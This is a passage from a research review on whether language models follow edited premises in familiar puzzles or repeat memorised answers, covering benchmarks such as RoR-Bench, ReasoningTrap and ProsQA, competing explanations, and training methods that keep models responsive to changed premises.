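| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |

The human scores show that the edited riddles were easier than the originals, so difficulty can't explain why the models did worse on them. But the study didn't test whether people would follow the edit to a riddle they knew. Each participant answered six questions, and the researchers excluded replies to riddles that the participant had already heard. The people therefore had no memorized answer to repeat, while the models evidently had one for many of the riddles.

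The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. A one-standard-deviation increase in the recitation score raised the odds of a correct answer by 43% on the original and lowered them by 24% on the edited version. Having memorized a riddle makes a model more likely to keep the original answer, but the model can still follow the edit. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same number of riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini solved 86% of the edited riddles and Claude solved 35%.

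In 90.8% of their errors on edited riddles, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there. This figure doesn't exactly measure how often they kept the original answer, because a model can invent a new trick, and an original answer can count as correct if it still fits. For example, in one original riddle, a prisoner will hang if he lies and lose his head if he tells the truth. He can save himself by saying that he will hang, because neither punishment then fits. In the edited version, the truth sets him free, so he can just tell the truth. But the old answer still works, and it counted as correct in the main scoring.

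The best models in this study were among the strongest available when it appeared in June 2026, but their developers have since released newer ones. Fascendini and colleagues also report that no model used its extended reasoning mode, so the scores may not match what users of that mode would see. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) includes a newer model, GPT-6.1, which scored 74.8%, the highest of nine models, on 255 puzzles written by members of an online forum. These puzzles are in their original form, however, so the score doesn't show whether the model would follow an edit.

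### Counting retained answers

Most of these studies record only whether the reply to an edited question was right. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, also counted how often models gave the original answer. They had found that some models could solve school maths problems without writing any reasoning, and they wanted to know whether those models had calculated the answer internally or remembered it.

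Researchers tested three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, all based on Qwen2.5 and trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The problems came from MGSM, a set of 250 school math problems in 11 languages. For each model and language, they kept the problems the model had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. They then changed one number in each problem and checked whether any of ten new attempts gave the original answer.

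| Model size | English, no written reasoning | English, written reasoning | Swahili, no written reasoning | Swahili, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 47% | 22% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 37% | 22% |

These figures overstate retention for two reasons. About 10% of the edited problems had the same answer as before, so repeating it was correct. Also, a problem counted as retention if any of ten attempts gave the original answer. If the attempts were independent and all the problems alike, a model that gave the original answer 4% of the time would do so at least once on about a third of the problems.

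As a control, Liu and colleagues reworded the problems without changing any numbers. Without written reasoning, the largest model still solved 81% of the English problems in at least one of ten attempts, and with written reasoning it solved 99%. They conclude that the models remember some answers but work out most of them. The results fit this conclusion but can't rule out that a model remembers the method for a familiar problem and only recalculates the result.

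The comparison between the two ways of answering is more reliable, because any overstatement affects both. Writing out their reasoning made all three models give the original answer less often in all 11 languages.

### Does long reasoning help?

Long-reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more chances to detect a changed premise but also more chances to reject it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim et al., 2025) describes an edited version of the Fibonacci puzzle, where the task is to calculate how a rabbit population grows from one breeding pair. In the edited version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile". A model without long reasoning answered that the population stays the same. A long-reasoning model reinterpreted the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual growth.

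Jang and colleagues collected 164 such problems in a test called ReasoningTrap. Eighty are altered puzzles, and the other 84 are competition maths problems from AIME and MATH-500 with an unusual condition added. Language models proposed and screened the added conditions, and a person then checked them. The next table compares models with and without long reasoning on edited questions from three of the studies.

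| Test | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| RoR-Bench, text | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 26.8% | same model, 25.1% |
| RoR-Bench, text | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 21.4% | same model, 23.8% |
| ReasoningTrap, AIME | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 45.8% | QwQ-32B, 42.5% |
| ReasoningTrap, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 40.9% | QwQ-32B, 34.8% |
| PHANTOM RECALL | GPT-4o, 29.5% | o3, 59.7% |
| PHANTOM RECALL | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58.4% |
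| PHANTOM RECALL | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46.3% | Claude Sonnet 4, 54.4% |

The RoR-Bench rows give the fairest comparison because they show the same model with and without long reasoning. Long reasoning raised Claude's score on the original problems by about 3 points and Gemini's by 8, but made little difference on the edited ones. The large gains on PHANTOM RECALL come from comparing different models, so they may reflect improvements other than long reasoning. Claude's gain there could also be due to chance, since Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed but missed 25 that the older model had solved.

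Jang and colleagues separated two kinds of failure on ReasoningTrap: failing to understand the new condition and failing to use it. Another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt and judged whether they reflected the condition. On the AIME problems, QwQ-32B passed this check in 81.8% of attempts and Qwen2.5 in 75.6%. Among the attempts that passed, QwQ got 49.2% right and Qwen2.5 got 59.1%. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that long reasoning can override a condition the model has understood.

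They also measured how far the written reasoning drifted towards the old solution:

contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution / all paragraphs

A program measured closeness by comparing numerical representations of the texts. Accuracy hardly changed until the contamination ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. When long-reasoning models gave a wrong answer, the later parts of their reasoning were more contaminated than the earlier ones. The measure is rough, since a paragraph that mentions the old method to reject it may also count as contaminated. Still, it can detect that a model kept the old method even when its final answer matches neither the original answer nor the edited one.

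The type of edit may explain why written reasoning reduced retention in the multilingual study but not on RoR-Bench. Liu and colleagues changed a number, so the old method still worked and only had to be repeated with the new number. RoR-Bench's edits make the old method wrong, so even applying it carefully leads to a wrong answer. GPT-2 with written steps followed most edits on ProsQA, where each step copies a statement from the question, whereas the models' steps in the ants puzzle copied a statement from a different question. Written steps seem to help when they start from the current premises, but a model may not do this with a puzzle it already knows.

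### Prompts that warn of a change

To test whether the models had mistaken the edits for typos, Yan and colleagues added a sentence to each RoR-Bench prompt guaranteeing that the problem was correct and asking the model to follow its literal meaning. The table shows the effect on five models.

| Model | Original | Original with warning | Edited | Edited with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1% | 86.2% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
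| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9% | 79.0% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 44.4% | 20.9% | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 86.1% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| Hunyuan Turbo-S | 86.1% | 86.6% | 19.4% | 17.3% |

The warning raised scores on edited problems by about 5 points and lowered scores on the originals by about 3, on average across all the models. Gemini 2.0 Pro lost far more on the originals than it gained on the edited problems. With the warning, models sometimes became too literal. For instance, when asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of fairness and refused to give a definite answer.

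Examples in the prompt also helped. Showing nine leading models the original problem and its solution before the edited one raised their scores by 5 points on average, and by 12.5 points when the prompt also included the warning. Showing five other edited problems with their solutions raised scores by 10 points. The highest score was 49.4%, which o1 reached when its prompt included both the original problem and the warning to read literally.

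Scores improved more on the problems without a solution, at least for some models. Adding the warning and one example of another unsolvable problem raised GPT-4.5 Preview's score on these problems from 13% to 58%, but raised DeepSeek-R1's only from 3% to 11%. Some of the gain may come from the example, which shows that "no solution" is an acceptable answer.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a longer prompt on their altered puzzles, with instructions to read the problem twice, work step by step, check the answer against the question, and avoid memorised solutions and any "standard" interpretation that the problem did not state. Accuracy rose for all five open models they tested, by between 4.7 points (Llama 3.1, from 30.9% to 35.6%) and 10.1 points (InternLM, from 26.8% to 36.9%). Because the prompt combines many instructions, it's unclear which helped. The researchers revised the prompt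 in response to errors on benchmark problems, so it may work less well on puzzles they had not examined. They give no scores for the original puzzles with this prompt, so it may have lowered accuracy on those, as the warning did for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

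## What retention shows about memorisation and reasoning

When a model gives the famous answer to a puzzle that an edit has changed, it is tempting to conclude that it was reciting all along. The argument runs as follows:

1. If someone reasons their way to an answer, the answer depends on the premises.
2. A decisive premise changed, and the model's answer did not.
3. So the model did not reason.
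4. So it recalled the answer.

The first step holds only for someone who makes no mistakes and accepts the premises as written. A person who assumes a changed word is a typo can reason carefully and still give the original answer.

The second step needs more than one pair of questions, because a model that guesses will sometimes give the original answer by chance. A model's confidence can also change while its answer stays the same. If a model gives "fep" a probability of 95% before the edit and 60% after it, it answers "fep" both times, but the edit has had an effect.

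The third step generalises from the edited question to the model's overall behaviour, but a model may work out the original answer properly and fail only on the edited version.

The last step assumes that recall is the only alternative to reasoning. The network that Kaushik and colleagues trained without premises is a counterexample, because it kept its original labels even on test questions it had never seen.

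### Five explanations and their predictions

At least five things can cause retention:

- **Item recall:** the model has stored the answer to this problem, and the edited version still triggers it.
- **Template recall:** the model applies a stored method that no longer fits.
- **Shortcut:** the model relies on a clue that the edit leaves in place.
- **Difficulty:** the edited question is harder than the original or unlike the training data.
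- **Correction:** the model takes the edit for a slip and answers the question it thinks the user meant.

The table lists the results we would expect from each in other tests. These predictions follow from the definitions and are only rough. "Unseen questions" are pairs whose original question was not in the training data.

| Explanation | Answer-preserving edits | Paraphrases | Unseen questions | Warning that the wording is intended | Written reasoning |
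|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item recall | right | right if the problem is still recognisable | no retention | may help | may help if the steps start from the new premises |
| Template recall | right if the old method still works | right | retention on familiar types of problem | may help | steps follow the old method |
| Shortcut | right unless the edit disturbs the clue | right unless the clue is in the wording | retention | little effect | less retention if the answer depends on the steps |
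| Difficulty | errors if these edits are as hard or unusual | errors only if the wording is unusual | errors spread over the possible answers | little effect | helps if the model needed more steps |
| Correction | right | right | retention only if the model can guess what was meant | much less retention | steps mention or assume a mistake |

Answer-preserving edits and paraphrases mainly help to show whether a model kept its original answer because the question was difficult. Unseen questions are the best test of whether it recalled the specific item, and warnings are the best test of whether it treated the edit as a mistake and corrected it. These explanations can also combine, since a model that has memorised a puzzle may be more likely to treat an altered version as a mistake.

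### ProsQA

Item recall can't explain the retention that Jin and colleagues found on ProsQA, because they kept the test questions out of training. Template recall doesn't fit well either, because the proper method, tracing the chain of categories, still works after the edit. A model that had stored this method would follow the edit.

It is implausible that the model mistook the edit for a slip and corrected it, because "Every wug is a zup" looks no more like a slip than "Every wug is a fep". General difficulty would not explain why COCONUT got nearly all the answer-preserving edits right, or why it chose the original answer far more often than it would have by guessing.

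The remaining explanation is a shortcut, which also fits the much higher CFR of the model that wrote out its steps. But a shortcut is hard to distinguish here from a narrower kind of difficulty. If a clue holds in every training graph and fails in the edited ones, the edited questions differ from the training data in exactly the way that affects a model using that clue.

### The ants on the triangle

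The cause is less clear in the altered ants puzzle. All three ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide, but the models gave the original answer of 3/4. Difficulty is an unlikely cause because the edited puzzle needs almost no calculation. Item recall fits, since 3/4 is the well-known answer. Template recall also fits, because the models went on to solve the original puzzle step by step. So does correction, since one model explicitly read the odd phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

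Three more versions of the puzzle would help to separate these explanations:

- Five ants on a pentagon all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The old method now gives 15/16, because only two of the 32 combinations of directions are safe. A model that still answers 3/4 is probably recalling the answer itself.
- The three ants become three trams on a triangular track, with the odd phrase unchanged. Item recall should produce fewer answers of 3/4, whereas correction should produce about as many as before.
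- The edited sentence becomes "Every ant walks clockwise." It no longer looks like a slip, so a model that was only correcting the wording should now answer 0.

Results from other puzzles suggest that such errors don't come mainly from models correcting what they take to be a mistake in the question. On RoR-Bench, telling models that the problem was correct as written raised their scores on edited problems by only about five points on average.

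### Removing the information

Removing the premises is a more direct way to test whether a model needs them. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver must work out the rules and apply them to new phrases.

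With the key information removed, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the questions correctly. Guessing explains some of these correct answers, because some are just a digit, a single letter, or yes or no. Excluding questions with such short answers, GPT-4o got 7% right.

The researchers then changed the spelling of each language to make its words unrecognisable while preserving its rules. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is "-siz" after e or i and "-suz" after o or u, so any exchange of letters has to keep these pairs of vowels together. With the new spelling and no key information, GPT-4o scored 2%, or 1% when easily guessed answers were excluded. Llama 3.3 70B's overall score fell less, from 5% to 3%.

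GPT-4o's successes in the original spelling therefore came mostly from stored knowledge, though not necessarily from having memorised the problems. One of its correct answers was the Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales", which a model that knows Welsh can produce without having seen the problem. The effect of respelling also persisted on problems from the 2025 competition, which had not been published when the test was run.

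With all the information present, the best models' scores fell from about 59% in the original spelling to 48% in the new one. Some of this drop may come from the strangeness of the text. When Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier problems to 172 people, those who got the respelled versions did 5.7% worse. The test without key information shows that a model can sometimes answer without the premises, but the model may still use them when they are there.

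A similar test would work on ProsQA. If "Every wug is a fep" were deleted instead of redirected, Tom would be neither a fep nor a zup. A model that traced the chain would have no basis for favouring either answer, but one that picked the candidate named at the end of fewer sentences would favour "fep" even more strongly.

### How often a paraphrase changes the answer

Models also change their answers for no good reason. *perturber* (2026) records cases from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, in which a typo or a doubled space in the question turned a correct answer into a wrong one. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

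Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical cases. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure does not show that the model is sensitive to gender. They argue that researchers should always compare the effect of an edit with that of a paraphrase.

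The paraphrase should also change about as much text as the edit. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, Llama 3.1 8B went from changing 6% of its answers to changing 14% on one of their medical questions. Comparing an edit with a paraphrase can still detect a real effect. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the same model's answers, 84 percentage points more than a paraphrase did.

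In a changed-premise test, the model should change its answer, so the baseline shows how often it could do so by accident. With only two candidate answers, a model that accidentally abandons the original answer will give the edited one. If harmless changes reversed 15% of a model's correct answers, a CFR of 0.17 would be poor evidence that it had used the changed premise.

COCONUT at epoch 48 was much more stable. It correctly answered all but 11 of the 345 questions with answer-preserving edits, so those edits turned at most 11 right answers into wrong ones. Its CFR of 0.17 therefore probably includes some real responses to the changed premise.

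Yang and colleagues also recommend comparing the probabilities of the answers as well as the answers themselves. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities before the edit (P) and after it (Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ · (P + Q)

KL(P‖M) is the sum of P(k) · log₂(P(k)/M(k)) over all the answers k. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. In the earlier example, where "fep" falls from 95% to 60% and "zup" takes the rest, the divergence is about 0.14, even though the answer stays the same. If the divergence for retained answers were much larger than paraphrases produce, the changed premise would have influenced the model, but not enough to change its answer.

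A language model wrote the paraphrases used for the baseline and may have changed the meaning of some. This would make the baseline too high and hide small real effects.

### Why following does not prove reasoning

A CFR well above the baseline would show that a model responds to the edit, but Jin and colleagues themselves warn that a high CFR may reflect shortcuts.

In ProsQA, the correct candidate's name tends to end fewer sentences than the other candidate's. Suppose a model trained on a dataset with the opposite pattern learned to pick the candidate whose name ends more sentences. If two sentences end with "fep" and one with "zup", it answers "fep". Changing "Every wug is a fep" to "Every wug is a zup" reverses the counts, so the model answers "zup" and appears to have followed the premise. Counting sentence endings can therefore produce either retention or following, depending on whether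 the model has learned to pick the name that ends fewer sentences or more. An edit that reversed the counts but preserved the correct answer would reveal that the model was counting, because its answer would change anyway.

### The dispute over altered analogies

In a long exchange about analogies, researchers have disagreed about what failures on altered problems show. The exchange began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which tested GPT-3 and 57 students on letter puzzles. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that it seemed to have developed an ability to reason by analogy.

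Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 did badly after simple changes, such as shuffling the alphabet, while people still did well. One shuffled alphabet contains the runs b f z t n and p d i c s. If b f z t becomes b f z n, then p d i c becomes p d i s, because n follows t and s follows c in this alphabet. A model that still used the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d. Lewis and Mitchell raised a similar objection in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*.

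The original researchers replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count letter positions, which language models do badly, so failure does not necessarily mean an inability to reason by analogy. In the table's terms, they attribute the failure to difficulty. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as people, using the code only to find letter positions.

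In that comparison, however, Webb and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the written reasoning rather than the ability to count.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argued that a solver can see that s follows c in the shuffled alphabet without knowing that c is the 24th letter. When they asked GPT-4 directly for the next letter in an altered alphabet, it was always right. Yet on the simplest puzzles, averaged over ordinary and altered alphabets, GPT-4 scored 45% and people scored 75%.

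Another test used grids of numbers with one entry missing. Moving the gap from the last position to a random one cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people scored 72% on the original grids and 77% on the altered ones. Counting does not obviously explain this drop. But GPT-4 still scored 79% when symbols replaced the digits, so unfamiliar content was not always a problem. A model that learned to continue text may be worse at filling a gap in the middle than at the end.

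The objection succeeds against the claim that these models reasoned as flexibly as people, but it doesn't show that the models were reciting. Lewis and Mitchell also found that people rely on surface clues. In a set of story analogies, they reworded the correct answers so that their sentences no longer resembled those in the question. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, the difference between the two drops may be due to chance. All the models in this exchange are now several generations old.

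### A direction between reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the difference between reasoning and recall inside the model. They studied four families of open models with seven to nine billion weights. One group of questions called for reasoning, such as a short calculation, and the other for memory, such as the capital of the United States. At each layer, they recorded the hidden state at the end of the question and subtracted one average from the other:

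r = average state for reasoning questions − average state for memory questions

A hidden state's position along the resulting direction, r, shows how far it lies towards one group or the other. GPT-4o had rated each question in MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects, for how much reasoning it required. These ratings closely matched the questions' positions along r, with rank correlations of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B.

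The researchers then pushed the hidden states along this direction while the model answered:

h′ = h + α · r

With a positive α, Llama's accuracy rose from 24.2% to 33.5% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro and from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K. Mistral gained only about one point on each. A negative α improved most scores on memory questions.

The closest Hong and colleagues came to a changed-premise test was GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers. Pushing the models away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a slight push raised GSM8K scores a little. The researchers suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could partly answer it from memory.

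The direction clearly affects performance, but it may represent the type of question rather than how the model answers it. The same direction separated the two groups across subjects, languages and answer formats, so it isn't just a marker of one topic. Still, a model can use recall or a shortcut to answer a question that calls for reasoning. The researchers also chose the sign of α according to the type of question and tuned its size on separate questions.

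Another test used 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose positions along r disagreed with GPT-4o's ratings. Shifting the hidden states made 21% of the answers correct, but accuracy on these questions could not have fallen because it started at zero.

Hong and colleagues report average accuracy on GSM-Symbolic but not how often the models gave the original answer, so it is unclear whether moving along r would make a model follow an edit. The contrast between reasoning and memory also leaves out shortcuts, the most likely cause of retention on ProsQA. Because Hong and colleagues define memorisation as inconsistent performance when a problem changes, their results can't show that this inconsistency comes from recall.

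## Training changes that keep models responsive

Hong and colleagues changed a trained model's answers by shifting its hidden states. Researchers can also intervene during training. On ProsQA, COCONUT stopped following most edits as training removed its written steps, so Jin and colleagues tried to restore what those steps had provided. Other researchers have changed the training data so that a model gets some training questions wrong if it ignores the premises.

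### A target for each latent state

When a latent state replaces "Every dax is a wug", the model no longer has to produce the word "wug" at that point. Latent supervision restores part of this requirement. The model must be able to predict, from the latent state alone, the first token of the category that the step reaches. The loss is

L = −1/(|T| + m) · [Σ log p(x | everything before x) + Σ log p(c_j | h_j)]

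The first sum is the ordinary COCONUT loss, taken over every word x in T, the text the model still has to write. The second sum covers the m steps that latent states replace, where h_j is the hidden state that stands in for step j and c_j is the first token of the category that step reaches. For the question about Tom with three latent states, the targets are the first tokens of "dax", "wug" and "fep". Each target has the same weight in the loss as a token of text. The trained model answers questions by the same procedure as before.

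These targets are imperfect. In a sample of 3,000 training questions, 17% of the targets shared their first token with another category in the same question, so a latent state could match its target without identifying the right category. The last target is also the beginning of the answer, so a model can match it just as well by taking a shortcut to the answer as by tracing the chain.

Jin and colleagues started from the epoch 5 checkpoint, when the model still wrote all its steps, and trained for two epochs instead of five at each number of latent states. They tested the final models with all the steps latent, and again with only two latent states, when the model could write the remaining steps. The table also includes stage replay, a second change to the training.

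| Training | Accuracy, all steps latent | CFR, all steps latent | Accuracy, two latent states | CFR, two latent states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6% | 0.10 | 89.5% | 0.10 |
| Latent supervision | 95.6% | 0.30 | 84.6% | 0.27 |
| Stage replay | 91.7% | 0.09 | 83.6% | 0.53 |
| Both changes | 95.8% | 0.28 | 88.0% | 0.56 |

For comparison, the model that always wrote its steps had an accuracy of 75.6% and a CFR of 0.725.

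With all steps latent, latent supervision roughly tripled CFR (95% interval for the gain, 15 to 24 points) and raised accuracy by six points. Runs from the epoch 15 checkpoint gave a similar result, with CFR rising from 0.13 to 0.29. But a model that guessed on every edited question would have a CFR of about 0.5, so even the improved model strongly favoured the original answer.

The model had these targets from the first latent state, but they did not prevent the first large loss of responsiveness. The supervised and standard models were still close at the third latent state, and the supervised model was consistently ahead only from the fourth onwards.

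### Keeping some steps in writing

Stage replay mixes examples from earlier stages into later training. Each time an example comes up, the model has a 30% chance of seeing it in an earlier form, with at least one step written out. In the runs from epoch 5, the most recent earlier form was the most likely. Late in training, a three-step question therefore appeared with all its steps latent 70% of the time, with one step written out 17% of the time, two 9% and three 4%.

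Replay made no difference to CFR when all the steps were latent. With two latent states, it raised CFR from 0.10 to 0.53, but accuracy was about six points lower than in the standard run.

The standard model scored almost the same in both tests, presumably because it answered at once even when it could have written more steps. Cui and colleagues observed this behaviour when they gave COCONUT fewer latent states than usual. They suspect that later stages of training overwrite what the model learned in earlier ones, and replay would prevent this by keeping the earlier format in use.

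The latent states probably contribute little to the gain from replay, because a model that writes out its last step can follow most of the edits by copying a sentence.

With both changes and two latent states, the model answered both questions correctly in 49% of pairs, compared with 55% for the model that wrote all its steps. It was also more accurate on the original questions. Partly written reasoning therefore looks like a reasonable compromise, although it gives up some of the brevity that latent reasoning is supposed to provide. Jin and colleagues call these results a proof of concept because they tested the changes only on GPT-2 and ProsQA.

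### Training on only the next step

Cui and colleagues reuse earlier formats more than stage replay does. At stage k, the share of examples in stage i's format is proportional to i + 1. With six latent states, the weights run from 1 to 7, so a quarter of the examples are in the current format, compared with 70% under stage replay.

This raised GPT-2's accuracy with all steps latent from 34.1% to 41.1% on an enlarged version of GSM8K. However, another table in the paper gives the improved model 34.1%, the same as ordinary COCONUT, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 33.5% on a version of the dataset with solutions in ordinary language.

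ProsQA needed a second change, next-step-only supervision, in the early stages of training. With one latent state, ordinary COCONUT learns to write "Every dax is a wug. Every wug is a fep. Tom is a fep.", whereas next-step-only supervision trains the model on just "Every dax is a wug." The model then doesn't see the answer after every question, so it has less opportunity to learn to predict the answer directly from the question.

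They then added strong noise to the latent states:

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCONUT | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Reuse of earlier formats | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Next-step-only supervision | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Both changes | 93.6% | 4.4% |

The fall to 4.4% is the intended result, because it means that the model now depends on its latent states. Accuracy without noise fell by about four points. Neither change was enough by itself, which fits the finding that stage replay alone did not help when all the steps were latent.

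However, 4.4% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the noise usually prevented any usable answer, as it did for the model with written steps. The test therefore shows that the answer depends on the latent states, but it doesn't show what those states contain. A model that picked a candidate by a shortcut and carried that choice through its latent states could fail under noise and still give its original answer after an edit. Cui and colleagues did not test edited questions, so the CFR of their repaired model is unknown.

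They also warn that stronger targets limit the number of alternatives a latent state can hold. When they sampled 100 answers to each GSM8K problem, the improved COCONUT gave an average of 15.8 different answers, while CoLaR, which has strong targets, gave 3.2. But the pattern isn't consistent, since SIM-CoT also has strong targets and gave 13.6, slightly more than CODI's 13.0. The variety was also of limited use, because at least one of the improved COCONUT's 100 answers was correct for 69% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 39%.

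### Training on both versions of a question

Adding edited questions to the training data makes a shortcut less rewarding. Suppose a model relies on a clue that the edit leaves unchanged, so that it gives the original answer the same probability p in both versions. That answer is correct in one version and wrong in the other, so with two candidates the average loss over the pair is

−½ · [ln p + ln(1 − p)]

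This loss is lowest when p = ½, where it equals the loss from guessing. On the original questions alone, a good clue could make the loss much lower. A clue that favours the original answer even more strongly after the edit, such as the number of sentences that end with each name, would also do no better than guessing on the pair.

Adding edited questions to the training data should work well as long as the edits don't introduce a new clue. A program that always edits the same way may leave a pattern that the model can learn instead. Jin and colleagues used their edited questions only for testing, so it is unclear whether training on such questions would preserve COCONUT's CFR.

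*AdaR* (Lai, Geng and colleagues, 2025) generates versions of maths problems with different numbers, runs code to calculate each answer, and uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The paper reports substantial gains in mathematical reasoning. A model that repeats a stored answer gets no reward on a version with a different answer. But the same method solves every version, so a model that applies a stored method without checking that it fits still gets full reward. This kind of training therefore addresses item recall much more directly than template recall.

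Reinforcement learning without such examples doesn't ensure that a model will follow a changed rule. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), when problems contained rules that contradicted real-world knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

### Passages with a substituted answer

Researchers trained models on altered passages before latent reasoning existed. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) wanted a model to answer from a passage if it was relevant, even when it contradicted the model's stored knowledge, and from stored knowledge otherwise. They prompted T5, a Google language model, to generate a plausible false answer, then replaced the true answer with it throughout the passage. One altered passage places the 1991 meeting that dissolved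 the Warsaw Pact in Russia instead of Hungary, and the model has to answer "Russia".

Training only on such passages might teach a model to repeat whatever a passage mentions, so Li and colleagues also included passages that did not answer the question. For these, the target was the answer the model had given before fine-tuning, without any passage. The model also had to state whether its answer came from the passage.

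The test used altered passages about facts that all the models had known before fine-tuning. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, scored 24 times as high after fine-tuning that included altered passages as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Including these passages made the models slightly worse at ignoring irrelevant text, but they learned hardly any of the false answers as facts. When asked the training questions without a passage, PaLM gave the false answers to 0.7% of them, compared with 0.6% before fine-tuning.

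Cleaner training data helped even without false passages. In ordinary fine-tuning, the target is the correct answer even when the passage doesn't support it, which rewards the model for ignoring the passage. After this training, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM gave the substituted answer to 15% of the test questions. The figure rose to 33% when Li and colleagues filtered the passages more carefully and changed the targets for irrelevant ones, and to 52% when they also left out TriviaQA, a dataset whose passages come from a search system and often don't support the answer. Goyal and colleagues later saw a similar benefit from removing examples that a model could answer without the passage.

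*COFFEQA* (2026) still uses the basic method. A language model replaces the answer and any words that depend on it grammatically, and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged.

### Do the gains reach new kinds of edit?

A model trained on substituted answers may learn only to accept substituted answers. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares several training methods on different tests, which can help check this. ConFiQA contains passages with false facts, some of which the model has to combine over several steps. In FaithEval, the conflict comes from a chain of reasoning that leads to a different conclusion. SQuAD has ordinary passages. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the expected answer.

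| Method | ConFiQA, single step | ConFiQA, several false facts | FaithEval | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 49.0% | 22.5% | 53.1% | 46.0% |
| Context-DPO | 76.7% | 67.7% | 53.7% | 45.8% |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7% | 87.7% | 64.4% | 53.3% |

Context-DPO, from the same researchers as ConFiQA, uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely. It greatly improved Llama's scores on ConFiQA but had almost no effect on FaithEval, so the model had learned to handle false facts without getting better at following passages in general.

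The method had almost no effect on another model, Qwen3 8B, whose scores stayed within 0.3 points of the original model's on every test. The small differences, even on ConFiQA, suggest that the training barely changed Qwen, so these results provide little evidence about transfer.

ProbeRAG, the paper's own method, improved Llama's scores on all the tests. A small classifier reads the model's hidden states and marks each statement that seems to contradict its stored knowledge. Fine-tuning then penalises the model for paying too little attention to the marked statements:

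L = (1 − λ) · L_text + λ · average of (1 − α_ij)

L_text is the usual loss on the text, α_ij is the attention weight from token i to a marked token j at or before position i, and λ balances the two terms. The gains can't all be attributed to the training, because ProbeRAG also uses GPT-4o to split each passage into single statements and keeps only those most similar to the question. The training would probably not help on ProsQA, since statements about invented categories don't contradict anything the model has learned.

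### Altering the reasoning instead of the question

Even when a model writes its steps, its answer may not depend on them. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, address this with Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization. The model first writes its reasoning T for a question X. A second model, the editor, then alters an operation to produce faulty reasoning T′, and training rewards the first model for changing its answer probabilities in response:

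L = L_task − λ · KL(p(answer | T, X) ‖ p(answer | T′, X))

L_task is the usual loss for a wrong answer, and the KL term grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

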